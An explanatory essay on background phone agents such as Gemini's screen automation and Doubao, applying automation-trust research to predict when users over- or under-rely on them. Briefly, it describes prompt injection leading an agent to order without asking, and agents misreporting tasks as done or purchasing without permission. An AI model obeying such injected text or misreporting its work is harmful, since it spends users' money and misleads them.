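# Over-trust and under-trust in phone agents that act in the background: what research on the misuse and disuse of automation predicts

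## What does a background phone agent do, and where does the user come in?

A background phone agent is an AI system that operates other apps on a phone while the owner does something else. The owner asks aloud for a sandwich or a ride to the airport and goes back to reading email. The agent opens the delivery or taxi app, looks for the right items and fills in the order. Google released one for Android in March 2026 as a beta feature of Gemini, its AI assistant, and calls it screen automation. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app Douyin, released a rival to consumers in September. Both can prepare a purchase to the point where only one more tap is needed to pay.

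### Reading a screen and tapping it

Programs usually communicate through channels that companies build for them. Gemini has such channels to Google's own services and to a few outside apps such as Spotify, as Singh explains in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (2026). A GUI agent instead uses the graphical user interface, the buttons and menus that a person sees. It reads the same screens as the owner and then taps, scrolls and types.

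Google's *Android Computer Control*, a guide for developers, describes the part of Android that makes this possible. The assistant takes a screenshot of the app, and an AI model infers the next useful action from it, such as a tap on the search box. The assistant then sends the app a simulated tap, swipe or piece of text and takes a new screenshot to see what changed. It repeats this until the task is done or it reaches a step left to the user. The app's developer does not have to change anything.

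As Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AOHP*, ordinary phone software ties a running app to the physical display, so an agent that needed the display would interrupt whatever the owner was doing on the phone. Their experimental version of Android and Google's version both avoid this by using a virtual display. Android draws the app onto a screen that exists only inside the phone, much as it would when casting to a television, and the agent taps on that screen. In Google's version, the assistant can work through up to six apps in turn, and the phone runs one such session at a time. An agent that works this way, out of the user's sight, is called a background agent.

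The loop sometimes fails. Zhao and colleagues gave an agent called OpenClaw 30 tasks in real apps, many of which required several apps. On standard Android, using the ordinary screens, it completed 54 percent on average, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. On their modified Android, which also supplies tidier descriptions of each screen and some direct commands, the figure rose to 76 percent. They built the tasks to be demanding, and OpenClaw is a different agent from Gemini, so these results are a poor guide to how often a lunch order fails. But they are a reason not to assume that an agent that can open an app and tap around in it will finish the task.

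### One sandwich, from request to checkout

9to5Google's *Gemini can now order your lunch as Android app control rolls out* (March 2026) describes a test on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra. The reviewer asked Gemini to "order a spicy chicken sandwich from Popeye's on Uber Eats". Working in the background, Gemini put the sandwich in the cart, skipped the pages that offer extras, and stopped at the last page. The phone then vibrated strongly and showed a notification, leaving the reviewer to choose a tip for the driver and place the order. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) includes a picture of such a notification, with the text "I've prepared your order. Complete it in the DoorDash app" and a button that opens DoorDash.

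Before starting a task, Gemini may ask the user for missing details and may show a plan for them to approve, according to Google's help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. The user also has to give permission, which Singh had to do separately for each app. A user who ignores the notification at the end loses nothing, though the items may stay in the cart.

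As the feature has spread, Gemini has continued to leave payment to the user. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a dinner order placed in November through Zomato, an Indian delivery app. Gemini got out of a settings screen it had landed on, found the restaurant and the dish, picked the right portion size, added a free dessert, and left Siddiqui to pay. Singh, testing a Pixel 10 later that month, also had to review the checkout page and pay himself.

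By the time the phone vibrates, though, the agent has already made several small choices, such as skipping the extras, picking a portion size and adding the dessert. The checkout page shows the results of those choices. A user who reads it can catch a wrong dish or quantity, but could hardly tell that a more suitable dish was two lines further down the menu.

### What the user can view, stop and approve

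While Gemini works, the user can tap "View progress" to watch the virtual phone live, tap "Take control" to finish the job by hand, or stop the task. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* describes a notification chip at the top of the screen that the user cannot dismiss while an automation is running, so a user who looks away still has a reminder. Google also plans a log of which assistants were active and which apps they used in the past 24 hours, which would help users work out afterwards what happened. In one of 9to5Google's tests, the live view locked the phone into a full-screen preview, and the reviewer had to force a restart to get out.

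Google divides sensitive steps into two groups. For some, Gemini may pause and have the user take over to type a password or card details, sign in, create an account, or finalize a transaction. For others, it "aims to" show a confirmation request, a prompt that asks the user to approve the next step before the agent carries it out. Google's examples are sending a message to a driver and changing a delivery address. A takeover requires the user to perform the step, whereas a careless "yes" to a confirmation request is enough for the agent to go ahead. This matters because a message to a driver is as hard to take back as a payment.

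Google has described the stop before payment in at least three ways, some firmer than others. It is most confident in *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a page of its online store, where it promises that Gemini "never spends your money" until the user has reviewed the details and tapped. In its account of security, Google writes only that Gemini "is designed to require user confirmation" before a purchase. On its help page, Google lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among the possible mistakes and makes the user responsible for unexpected purchases.

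These accounts are consistent if the store page describes the intended behavior and the help page describes what can go wrong. The agent behaved as intended in the reviewers' orders, but a handful of orders cannot rule out a rare failure. Google names prompt injection as one possible cause. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page, an email or an app's content for the agent to read and obey, and those instructions might tell it to place an order without asking.

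The other mistakes on Google's list are more ordinary. Gemini may tap the wrong button, add the wrong quantity, forget an item, report a task as done when it is not, or hand the user a step it could have done itself. The list doesn't include how often each mistake happens, so users have to learn from experience how closely to check.

### From six apps to 134

The number of apps in which such mistakes can happen has grown quickly. In March 2026 screen automation worked with six apps: Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. In July Google gave the number as more than 40. On November 12 Siddiqui found the list that Google's servers send to phones. It had 114 apps on the stable version of Android 17, up from 106 two days earlier, and another 20 on a test version, for a total of 134. A listing does not guarantee that the automation works. Microsoft Word and Outlook were on the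 list, but Gemini could not yet operate them directly. Gemini cannot operate an unlisted app at all, which was the case for the Indian delivery service Swiggy in November.

The feature began in the United States and South Korea. On November 10, Google extended it to Britain, India and Japan for adults with a Pixel 10, Pixel 11 or Galaxy S26, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*. Google has also added restaurant reservations to the food, grocery and ride tasks available on the Pixel 10, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop*.

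### Where ByteDance's agent hands over

ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, is built into the nubia NaviX Ultra, a phone that went on sale in China on September 16, 2026. It too works by simulated taps, a function that was still in beta at launch, according to Ma (2026), *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*. In 吕 (2026), *一手实测努比亚“豆包AI手机”，支付环节交还用户执行*, a hands-on test for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the reporter asked Doubao for a hot latte. Doubao could not use the shopping apps Taobao and JD.com, so it proposed Douyin instead. Once the reporter gave permission, it chose a branch of Luckin Coffee there, but it left the payment to the reporter. It declined to book travel tickets, on the ground that this involves identity documents and payment passwords.

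For taxi rides, however, the user can consent to payment once, in advance, for future trips. After the user turns on password-free payment for the taxi service Cao Cao, a standing permission to charge the account, Doubao can plan a trip and the order can go through inside Doubao's own app. This gives the agent more freedom than Google's handover does, and is closer to letting agents pay by themselves under a spending cap. Its use is limited for now because many app makers refuse Doubao's automation. By mid-October, 151 apps had rejected it, including WeChat, Taobao and the payment service Alipay, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*.

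### Free to look away, advised to watch

Google advertises screen automation as a way to save users' attention. Its February announcement describes Gemini working in the background, "leaving you free to keep using your phone", and Google's *A more intelligent Android on Samsung Galaxy S26* suggests sending a text or checking email in the meantime. In *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, Brooks (2026) promised that Gemini "handles the logistics while you stay in the moment". One example on the store page is a person who calls a car at the end of a good date without interrupting the conversation.

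On its help page, however, Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" while Gemini is at work, and tells users to be extra watchful when a task is important or a mistake could be a problem. Even the February announcement, which presents the user as free to do other things, has a footnote that reads "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed."

Even a user who reconciles them by watching only the tasks that matter, as "extra watchful" suggests, would have to watch most tasks, because the everyday ones on offer (meals, rides and groceries) nearly all end in a payment. Watching also removes most of the feature's benefit. 9to5Google found it no faster than filling the cart by hand and saw its value in getting that done "while you're doing other things", so a user who follows the whole order on the live view saves some tapping but no time. When the feature reached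 the Pixel 10 in March, subscribers to Google's top plan could make up to 120 requests a day, according to Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks*, which is more than anyone is going to watch.

Singh couldn't help watching, out of fascination with an app that was operating itself. That fascination will presumably wear off. Users will then probably do much of their checking at the handover, when they come back from something else to a full cart and a payment button.

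### Relying too much, relying too little

Researchers who study how people work with machines have terms for what can go wrong at that moment. Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do. It can cover part of a job. In Google's version, the agent fills the cart and the user still pays.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the agent will serve the user's goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behavior of letting the agent act without checking or taking over. The two often go together, but people can rely on an agent without much trust. Someone late for a train, for example, may doubt that the agent entered the right pickup point and confirm the ride anyway. People can also check an agent without particularly distrusting it, as Singh did when watching the live view.

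In research on automation, misuse means relying on automation more than its performance warrants, and the term doesn't imply fraud or bad intentions. An example is someone who pays for the groceries every week without opening the cart, although the agent sometimes gets quantities wrong. Disuse means rejecting or neglecting automation that would have done the job well. Someone who types in the same coffee order every morning because an agent "can't be trusted with money" is spending time unnecessarily if the agent would have got the order right and stopped before payment. The matching attitudes are over-trust and under-trust, which mean trusting the agent more or less than its performance on the action in question warrants.

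The last few words of that definition matter because mistakes are more serious in some actions than in others. If the agent puts the wrong pizza in the cart, the user can correct it with a tap. An irreversible action is one whose effects the user cannot undo, or can undo only with considerable effort or expense, such as making a payment or sending a message that the driver has already read. It may make sense to let an agent fill the cart unsupervised but check its work carefully before it pays, even if its error rate is the same for both tasks.

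Whether people make that distinction is uncertain. A busy user might approve the payment without checking it, along with every step before it, and a user who is afraid of losing money might refuse to let the agent use the cart at all. The question is whether people rely too much or too little on a background agent when its actions cannot be undone.

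## Why do people over-rely on automation or refuse to use it, according to Parasuraman and Riley?

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automation into four categories: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the ordinary case, where a person chooses to turn the automation on or off. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how well people will perform the job that remains. Pilots have long been the standard example in automation research, and Bender et al. (2025) still describe how pilots handle cockpit systems as use, misuse or disuse.

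Unlike pilots, phone owners receive no training and do not have to use the agent or monitor it. The causes that Parasuraman and Riley identified may well apply to phones too, but the size of each effect in a cockpit or laboratory is a weak guide to its size on a phone.

### The choice to switch it on

Parasuraman and Riley named trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether people use automation. People also seem to weigh their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray tested this with a simulated plant for pasteurizing orange juice. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days and could control each of its three subsystems automatically or by hand. One subsystem failed from time to time. According to *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council report on air traffic control, participants chose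 manual control when their confidence in their own skill exceeded their trust in the automation, and automatic control otherwise.

That confidence can be badly misplaced. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment by Moes and others in which 67 percent of college students chose to ignore an automated aid, even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. This is a clear case of disuse, because the students knew the aid had been more accurate than they were.

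Almost anyone can order a sandwich correctly, so phone owners would seldom use an agent if they considered only whether it would do the task better than they would. The agent's appeal is that it saves time and attention, so people would probably turn to it when they are busy.

The evidence that people use automation more when their workload is high is mixed. Pilots who flew several scenarios in an Airbus A320 simulator said their two main reasons for choosing automation were workload and the urgency of the situation. But when researchers varied the workload experimentally, both pilots and other participants were little or no more likely to choose automation as the work got harder. The National Research Council suggests that workload may have to last for a while before it affects the choice, since participants in these studies also mentioned fatigue.

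Using automation also takes effort, which researchers call cognitive overhead. An operator may have to set it up, decide whether it is worth using, and compare its answer with their own. For a phone agent, this effort includes wording the request, giving permission for the app, answering questions and reading the plan. Someone in a hurry may find it easier to tap through a familiar order by hand.

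Risk is the least settled of these influences. Riley suggested that it might change how people weigh trust against self-confidence, and only some of the links in his model of automation use had experimental support. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that when failure carries a heavy penalty, people will put more effort into the task themselves and rely less on the machine, sometimes to the point of disuse. They mention interviews with Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems. This evidence is suggestive, but soldiers may switch a system off for many reasons, and the team's own experiments had not varied the stakes. Risk could also make people rely on automation more, since a driver who needs a taxi and can't safely look at the phone runs a risk by *not* using the agent.

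People also differ widely in how readily they use automation. Some of Lee and Moray's participants tended to use manual control and others automation, and they rarely changed the setting within a session, even after a failure. If phone owners behave the same way, their first few choices could last a long time, and two people with the same phone could end up with opposite habits.

Parasuraman and Riley thought the choice was hard to predict because of these individual differences and because the influences interact. A heavy workload, for example, makes automation more attractive but also makes the cognitive overhead harder to bear, so a very busy person may refuse help that a moderately busy one would accept. Knowing that someone is busy, or that they trust the agent, is therefore not enough to predict whether they will use it.

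### Misuse by not looking

Once automation is running, people may stop watching it. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that misuse can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. The 1972 crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which the National Research Council recounts, is a classic case of failed monitoring. The crew were busy with a possible landing gear fault when the autopilot disengaged, and they didn't notice, although their instruments showed that the plane was descending. A controller saw that the plane was losing altitude and asked about it, but ambiguously. The crew did not catch the problem, and the plane crashed in the Florida Everglades.

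The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket Island after its satellite navigation failed without any obvious sign. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours, according to Lee and See (2004) in *Trust in Automation*. The crew had other sources of information about the ship's position but did not check them.

Either crew could over-rely on the equipment without explicitly believing it was perfect, simply because they had something else to do or nothing prompted them to look. Parasuraman and Riley listed workload among the factors that affect monitoring, along with the automation's reliability and consistency and how noticeable the indicators of its state are. In Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, people with other tasks missed more failures, especially if the automation performed at a steady level.

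Android's notification chip and vibration are fairly noticeable, but they show only that the agent is running or has finished. If an agent adds the wrong quantity and then reports success, it has failed as quietly as the ship's navigation did, because the phone vibrates just as it would for a correct order.

A single bad order may not make people more careful with a phone agent. Riley found that students and pilots did not delay turning automation back on after it had failed. The National Research Council calls such findings surprising, because earlier studies had suggested that trust recovers slowly. It tentatively suggests that people who have come to rely on generally dependable automation disregard an occasional failure. That may be sensible when the agent is ordering sandwiches, but less so when the next failure could be an expensive purchase that the user cannot cancel.

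### Misuse by taking what the machine offers

Biased decisions are a different problem, because a person can pay attention and still give the machine's suggestion too much weight. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka called this automation bias, meaning that people use the automation's output as a shortcut instead of seeking out and thinking through the information themselves.

Dzindolet and colleagues open their paper with a fatal crash from December 1995. The crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending towards Cali in Colombia, typed part of the code for a navigation beacon into the flight computer. The computer listed the matching beacons, with one at Bogotá at the top, and the crew picked it out of habit. As instructed, the computer turned the plane towards Bogotá, which was behind it, and the plane flew into a mountain. A background agent that picks the first of two similarly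 named restaurants can make the same kind of mistake, and the owner sees only the restaurant it picked.

A suggestion can also narrow the options people consider. In a study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan. A checkout page that leaves out the rest of the menu could have the same effect.

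Experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that the order of events matters. Participants looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was there. An automated "contrast detector" also judged each photograph, and in one experiment it gave its verdict before participants answered. They were wrong 27 percent of the time when the detector was wrong and 13 percent of the time when it was right. The team took this to mean that misuse was more common than disuse.

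Disuse prevailed in other experiments, where participants gave their answers before seeing the detector's verdict. They then chose whether a small reward in cafeteria coupons would depend on their own answers or the detector's. Among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81 percent still chose their own.

The gap between 27 and 13 percent doesn't show on its own that people relied too much on the detector, because even someone who used it sensibly would make more mistakes when it was wrong than when it was right. The experiments also measured different things, the accuracy of individual answers in one case and a single choice about a reward in the other. Dzindolet and colleagues call the evidence for automation bias indirect.

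Still, a phone agent always presents its answer first, which is the sequence that favored misuse. It fills the cart before the owner has looked at the menu, so the owner has no independent answer to compare with it. An owner who already knows what the order should contain, and roughly what it should cost, can check the cart more easily than one who asked for "something for dinner".

### Disuse and the alarm that cries wolf

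Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. As Dzindolet and colleagues recall, they described real disasters that happened because people ignored warnings they did not trust. Disuse can also begin without an alarm, as in the paper mills Lee and See cite, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. But false alarms are the easiest cause to analyze and the most relevant to an agent that can interrupt its owner.

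An experiment by Getty and others shows the effect in a mild form. Participants tracked a target on a screen while responding to a visual alert, with financial bonuses for doing both well and penalties for doing either badly. As the researchers lowered the share of genuine alerts from 75 percent to 25 percent, participants responded more and more slowly to the genuine ones. Their reaction was reasonable, since there is less reason to hurry when an alert is usually false.

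False alarms are hard to avoid even with a very good detector, because the events people most want to detect are rare. Parasuraman and Riley thought designers often overlooked the base rate, or how common an event is, when deciding how sensitive to make an alarm. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that detects 99.9 percent of hazards and goes off falsely in about 6 percent of safe cases. If 1 case in 1,000 is hazardous, only about 1 alarm in 60 is real.

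The same arithmetic applies to a warning that an agent's purchase may be wrong. Suppose that the warning catches 95 percent of wrong purchases but also flags 5 percent of right ones. These rates are invented for illustration. The share of warnings that are genuine is then

(0.95 × p) / (0.95 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)),

where p is the proportion of purchases that are wrong. The table shows what happens in 100,000 purchases as the agent improves.

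| Wrong purchases | Genuine warnings | False warnings | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The warning system is equally good in every row, but the owner has less reason to believe a warning as the agent makes fewer errors. If 1 purchase in 1,000 is wrong, the owner would have to check more than 50 warnings, on average, to find one genuine error. To make half the warnings genuine at that error rate, the designer would have to cut false warnings from 5 percent of correct purchases to about 0.1 percent.

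Warnings can be worth checking even when most are false alarms. If 1 in 100 purchases is wrong, a flagged purchase is 16 times as likely to be wrong as an average one, and glancing at the cart takes a few seconds. An owner who ignores every warning because "they're always wrong" may be making a mistake, but it is an easy habit to fall into when five out of six checks turn up nothing.

Google's agent stops before every payment, which is an extreme case. These stops catch all the wrong purchases but also interrupt all the right ones, so the share of stops that involve an error equals the agent's error rate. They give the owner a chance to check each order but no hint about which orders need checking.

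Designers can make alarms less sensitive, but the alarms may then miss real dangers. Engineers reduced the nuisance alarms on one DC-9 airliner by making its wind-shear warning less sensitive while the flaps were moving, and in 1994 the warning failed to sound during a violent downdraft at Charlotte, North Carolina. Farber and Paley, who studied collision warnings for cars, pointed out that drivers might not react quickly to a system with no false alarms, because they might hear it for the first time just before a crash.

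Honesty about false alarms may help a little. The National Research Council suggests telling users that some false alarms are inevitable when the hazard is rare. In an experiment by Bliss and colleagues, people ignored alarms less often after the researchers publicized how trustworthy the alarms were. A phone could similarly tell its owner how often its purchase warnings are right, provided that the rate is reasonably high.

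### False alarms do wider damage than missed ones

Meyer later suggested a distinction between compliance and reliance in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting when a warning system's alarm sounds, and reliance, in this narrower sense, means taking no action while the alarm is silent. It would be rational for false alarms to weaken only compliance and for missed problems to weaken only reliance. If an alarm often sounds for nothing but never misses a problem, people can still safely do nothing while it is silent.

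People do not quite behave that way. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a target with a joystick while watching an awkward gauge. Students pressed a key if the gauge's value left a permitted range, and this failure happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

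Participants whose alarm missed failures tracked the target less well because they also watched the gauge. But when the alarm sounded, they reacted in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. Participants whose alarm gave false warnings took 1.69 seconds to react to a genuine one, apparently because they double-checked the gauge first, whereas people with no alarm took only 0.91 seconds. They also tracked the target less well while the alarm was silent, even though this alarm never missed a failure.

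One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. A false alarm interrupts a person who can see at once that nothing is wrong, while a miss may go undetected. The annoyance may then spread to the whole system. The groups had only about eight people each, and other experiments have found that misses also weaken compliance somewhat, so the division between the effects of false alarms and misses may be less clear than these results suggest. Even in the false-alarm group, 56 percent of the alarms were genuine, a far higher share than for the purchase warnings in the table once the agent gets 99 orders in 100 right.

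For a phone agent, this means that needless warnings may take time to dismiss and also make the owner reluctant to leave the agent alone between warnings. If so, the owner gains little from having it work in the background.

### Abuse, or leaving people the remainder

Some of these problems begin when the automation is designed, before anyone uses it. Designers often start from an error or a cost that a machine could remove, and automate whatever the technology can handle. They leave the rest to the person, so the human job becomes a by-product of the machine, as Parasuraman and Riley put it in their account of automation abuse. The National Research Council calls this technology-centered design and acknowledges that it often succeeds in cutting costs and eliminating some kinds of error.

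The work that automation leaves to people can be hard. A flight management computer normally reduces the crew's work, but if air traffic control changes the runway late in the flight, the crew may have to reprogram the computer during the final approach, when they have the least time. When Wiener surveyed airline pilots in the 1980s, a third agreed that automation reduced their workload and a third disagreed.

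Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. For example, a person whose whole job is to watch a machine that rarely fails will find it hard to keep watching. And if an employer insists on a tool that the operators distrust, they may look for ways to disable it, which one researcher called "creative disablement".

The description only partly fits phone agents. The agent searches, chooses and types because an AI model can do those things, while the owner keeps the password, the payment and, under Google's terms, the responsibility for unexpected purchases. But Google presumably left the payment to the owner on purpose, as a safeguard, and no manager makes anyone use the feature. The fit depends on whether the designers considered how well a person who has just been reading email can judge a cart that the agent filled. If they merely assumed that the owner would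 check it, the owner's role is the kind of remainder that Parasuraman and Riley had in mind.

### Three predictions for phone agents

Three predictions about phone agents follow fairly naturally from the causes Parasuraman and Riley identified, though they wrote ten years before the first iPhone and made no such predictions themselves.

1. Busy users of a steadily reliable agent will miss its errors. If the agent has filled twenty carts correctly and the owner is answering messages, a wrong quantity in the next cart should get through more often than it would with an owner who has nothing else to do. This prediction has the best support of the three, from accidents as well as experiments. It would be in trouble if busy users caught as many errors as idle ones, or if people watched a steady agent as closely as an erratic one.

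2. Higher risk will reduce use. People should be less willing to let an agent pay than to let it fill a cart, and less willing to let it make a large payment than a small one. The support here is thinner and comes mostly from the reasoning of Dzindolet and colleagues. The prediction concerns the decision to hand over a task, so it can be true together with the first one. Someone might hesitate for weeks before allowing an agent to pay and then, having allowed it, stop checking.

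3. Users will ignore frequent needless prompts. They may not ignore them completely, since the students in Meyer's 2001 experiment kept responding to uninformative warnings to the end. But ignoring a prompt has an unusual consequence on a phone. An operator who ignores an alarm usually carries on as before, whereas an owner who has stopped reading confirmation requests taps "yes" to get rid of them, and the agent goes ahead and pays. Distrust of the prompts would then produce over-reliance on the agent. Other owners may get tired of the interruptions and go back to ordering by hand.

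## What is well-calibrated trust, according to Lee and See, and can experience produce it?

Lee and See built their 2004 review around comparing people's trust in automation with what the automation can do. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether an owner who pays for lunch without opening the cart is careless or has an excellent agent. Lee and See wanted designers to aim for trust that fits the automation, which is sometimes less trust than people already have.

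### An attitude that guides behavior

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, an expectation about an uncertain outcome, held by a person who is vulnerable because they have something to lose if the agent fails. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See thought these definitions confused trust with its effects. They borrowed a framework from Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior.

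On a phone, the chain might begin with the owner's belief that the agent got the last five orders right. The owner then feels comfortable leaving an order to it (the attitude), decides to use it for tonight's dinner (the intention) and does so (the behavior). Workload, perceived risk and the effort of setting up the automation also affect the intention, and a person who intends to use the automation may run out of time to switch it on. Trust therefore guides reliance but doesn't determine it, so how often people use an agent is a poor measure of how much they trust it.

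Self-confidence also interferes with calibration. Lee and See describe a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. By the same logic, an owner might forgive an agent's mistake with a food order in a foreign city but stop using the agent after a similar mistake at the local pizzeria.

According to Lee and See, trust matters most when people cannot watch the automation directly or fully understand it. A background agent meets both conditions, because it works out of sight and hardly any owner could explain how its AI model picks the next tap.

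### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and ability in three ways.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. If an agent fills 95 out of 100 shopping carts correctly, an owner who expects about that rate is well calibrated, and one who expects perfection over-trusts it. Lee and See draw good calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Calibration is hard to measure because there is no agreed way to convert a trust rating of 8 out of 10 into an error rate.

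Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in the automation's ability. Suppose an agent almost never gets a repeat coffee order wrong but makes a mistake in one out of ten long grocery lists. An owner with good resolution trusts it much more with the coffee. An owner with poor resolution may expect about 95 percent success with both, which is right on average if the two kinds of order are equally common. That owner over-trusts the agent with groceries and under-trusts it with coffee, and a survey that measured only overall trust in the agent would miss both errors.

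Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. With high functional specificity, an owner might trust the agent to find a restaurant but not to set the pickup point for a taxi. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the agent's performance changes. If a delivery company redesigns its app and the agent starts tapping the wrong buttons, the owner's trust should fall that week and recover once the agent handles the new layout correctly.

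For payments, functional specificity probably matters most. An owner can know how good the agent is at ordering in general and still not know how it behaves in the last step before money leaves the account.

### What people have to go on

People can base their trust on what the automation does, how it works, or why someone built it. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose. Twenty correct lunch orders are evidence of performance. An owner who has seen in the live view that the agent reads the screen knows something about its process, and might expect trouble in an app with an unusual layout. Purpose is what the designers intended. Automation has no intentions of its own, as Lee and See point out, but it embodies theirs, so an owner may reasonably wonder whether an agent is looking for the best meal or for a restaurant that pays to be recommended.

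A new owner hasn't yet seen the agent perform, so their initial trust must be based on something else. According to Lee and See, in Muir and Moray's (1996) experiments with a simulated milk pasteurization plant, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it and only later judged its dependability and predictability. That order may not hold generally. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiments with a rebuilt plant and 12 students and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout.

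This disagreement doesn't undermine Lee and See's position, because they argued that trust develops from whatever information is available, not in fixed stages. For a phone agent, the earliest information is often advertising. Google's promise that Gemini "never spends your money" without a review is a statement about purpose that people can read before they place their first order.

Trust that has several grounds is stronger than trust based on reliability alone, but the grounds can conflict. Lee and See cite research showing that managers damaged trust especially badly when their actions contradicted their stated intentions. Similarly, if an agent is described as one that "never spends your money", an unexpected purchase could damage trust out of proportion to the amount spent.

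### Reasoning, reputation and feeling

People also process this information in different ways. Analytic processing is deliberate reasoning, such as counting an agent's past mistakes and weighing how much harm another would do. Analogical processing relies on categories, rules and reputation, such as trusting an agent because a well-known company made it or a friend recommends it. Gossip had this kind of influence in the alarm experiments by Bliss and colleagues, where it offset the effect of false alarms even though it understated how common they were.

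The affective route works through emotion. An owner who finds a strange charge on the account feels alarmed before working out what happened. Lee and See thought that feelings influence reasoning about trust more than reasoning influences feelings. This helps explain why people respond to surface details. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as quick responses, a physical address and photographs of the organization. Pilots were more inclined to follow a decision aid blindly when its advice came with detailed pictures. A good photograph of a sandwich on a checkout page may also reassure the owner, although it is no evidence that the agent chose the right sandwich.

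### Using the agent to learn about it

Trust affects how much people rely on automation, and relying on it gives them the experience that changes their trust. How much they can learn without relying on the automation depends on what it does. A pilot can judge a system that highlights possible targets by comparing its display with the view outside, without acting on it. But people cannot see how well an automatic pump controller works unless they let it control the pump. A phone agent is like the pump controller, because an owner who never gives it an order never finds out whether it would have carried the order out correctly.

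Small differences in initial trust can therefore grow. Suppose one owner trusts the agent just enough to try it, and another is slightly too wary. The agent orders ten good lunches for the first owner, who comes to trust it more, while the second keeps ordering by hand and has no reason to reconsider. Lee and See thought this loop could explain why people often end up using automation either all the time or not at all. They also cite evidence that when a system is unreliable early on, people trust and use it less even after it has improved.

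The loop can also produce over-trust. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Their trust may therefore keep growing despite occasional faults. An owner who has stopped opening the cart will count an order as another success if they don't notice that an item is wrong.

### How trust falls and recovers in a simulated plant

Lee and Moray measured part of this loop in a 1992 experiment with their simulated pasteurization plant, which had two pumps and a heater. As *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the experiment, participants completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose only mildly while the pump was reliable. Failures generally move trust much more than successes.

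Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce. In simplified notation, it is

T = 0.57 T′ − 0.74 F + 0.296 F′ + 0.062 P − 0.013 P′,

where T is trust on the current trial, F is the size of the fault and P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. A prime marks the value on the previous trial. F runs from 1 to 4, for faults in which the pump's output differed from its setting by 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent on average.

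The equation predicts that if the largest fault lasts for one trial and performance stays the same, trust drops by about 3 points out of 10. Trust is still half a point below its old level on the next trial, and about 0.3 points below on the one after that. If the fault also cuts performance by 20 percentage points on that trial, trust drops by about 4.2 points and is still nearly a full point down on the next trial. If the fault continues, trust keeps sinking from one trial to the next, even with steady performance, towards a level about 4 points below where it started.

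Trust recovered less fully than the equation implies. Lee and See report that it did not return fully to its old level when the automation became reliable again. One reason may be that operators had switched to manual control and so could not see the improvement. Lee and See also report that people could adapt to a continuing fault once they understood it, and that a small fault with unpredictable results could reduce trust more than a large constant one. An agent that always leaves out the napkins may therefore lose less trust than one that makes a different small mistake every week.

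Trust also partly predicted what the operators did. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with such a plant. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's general bias towards manual or automatic control accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. That is an impressive fit for a psychological model, though trust alone must account for less.

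These operators had advantages that phone owners lack. They met several faults in a few hours, they could see on the display when a pump was off its setting, and the researchers asked them about their trust after every trial. The results show that trust can follow the automation's behavior when that behavior is visible and faults are frequent, but not that it will when an agent fails once a year in the background.

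### Abandoning an algorithm that errs

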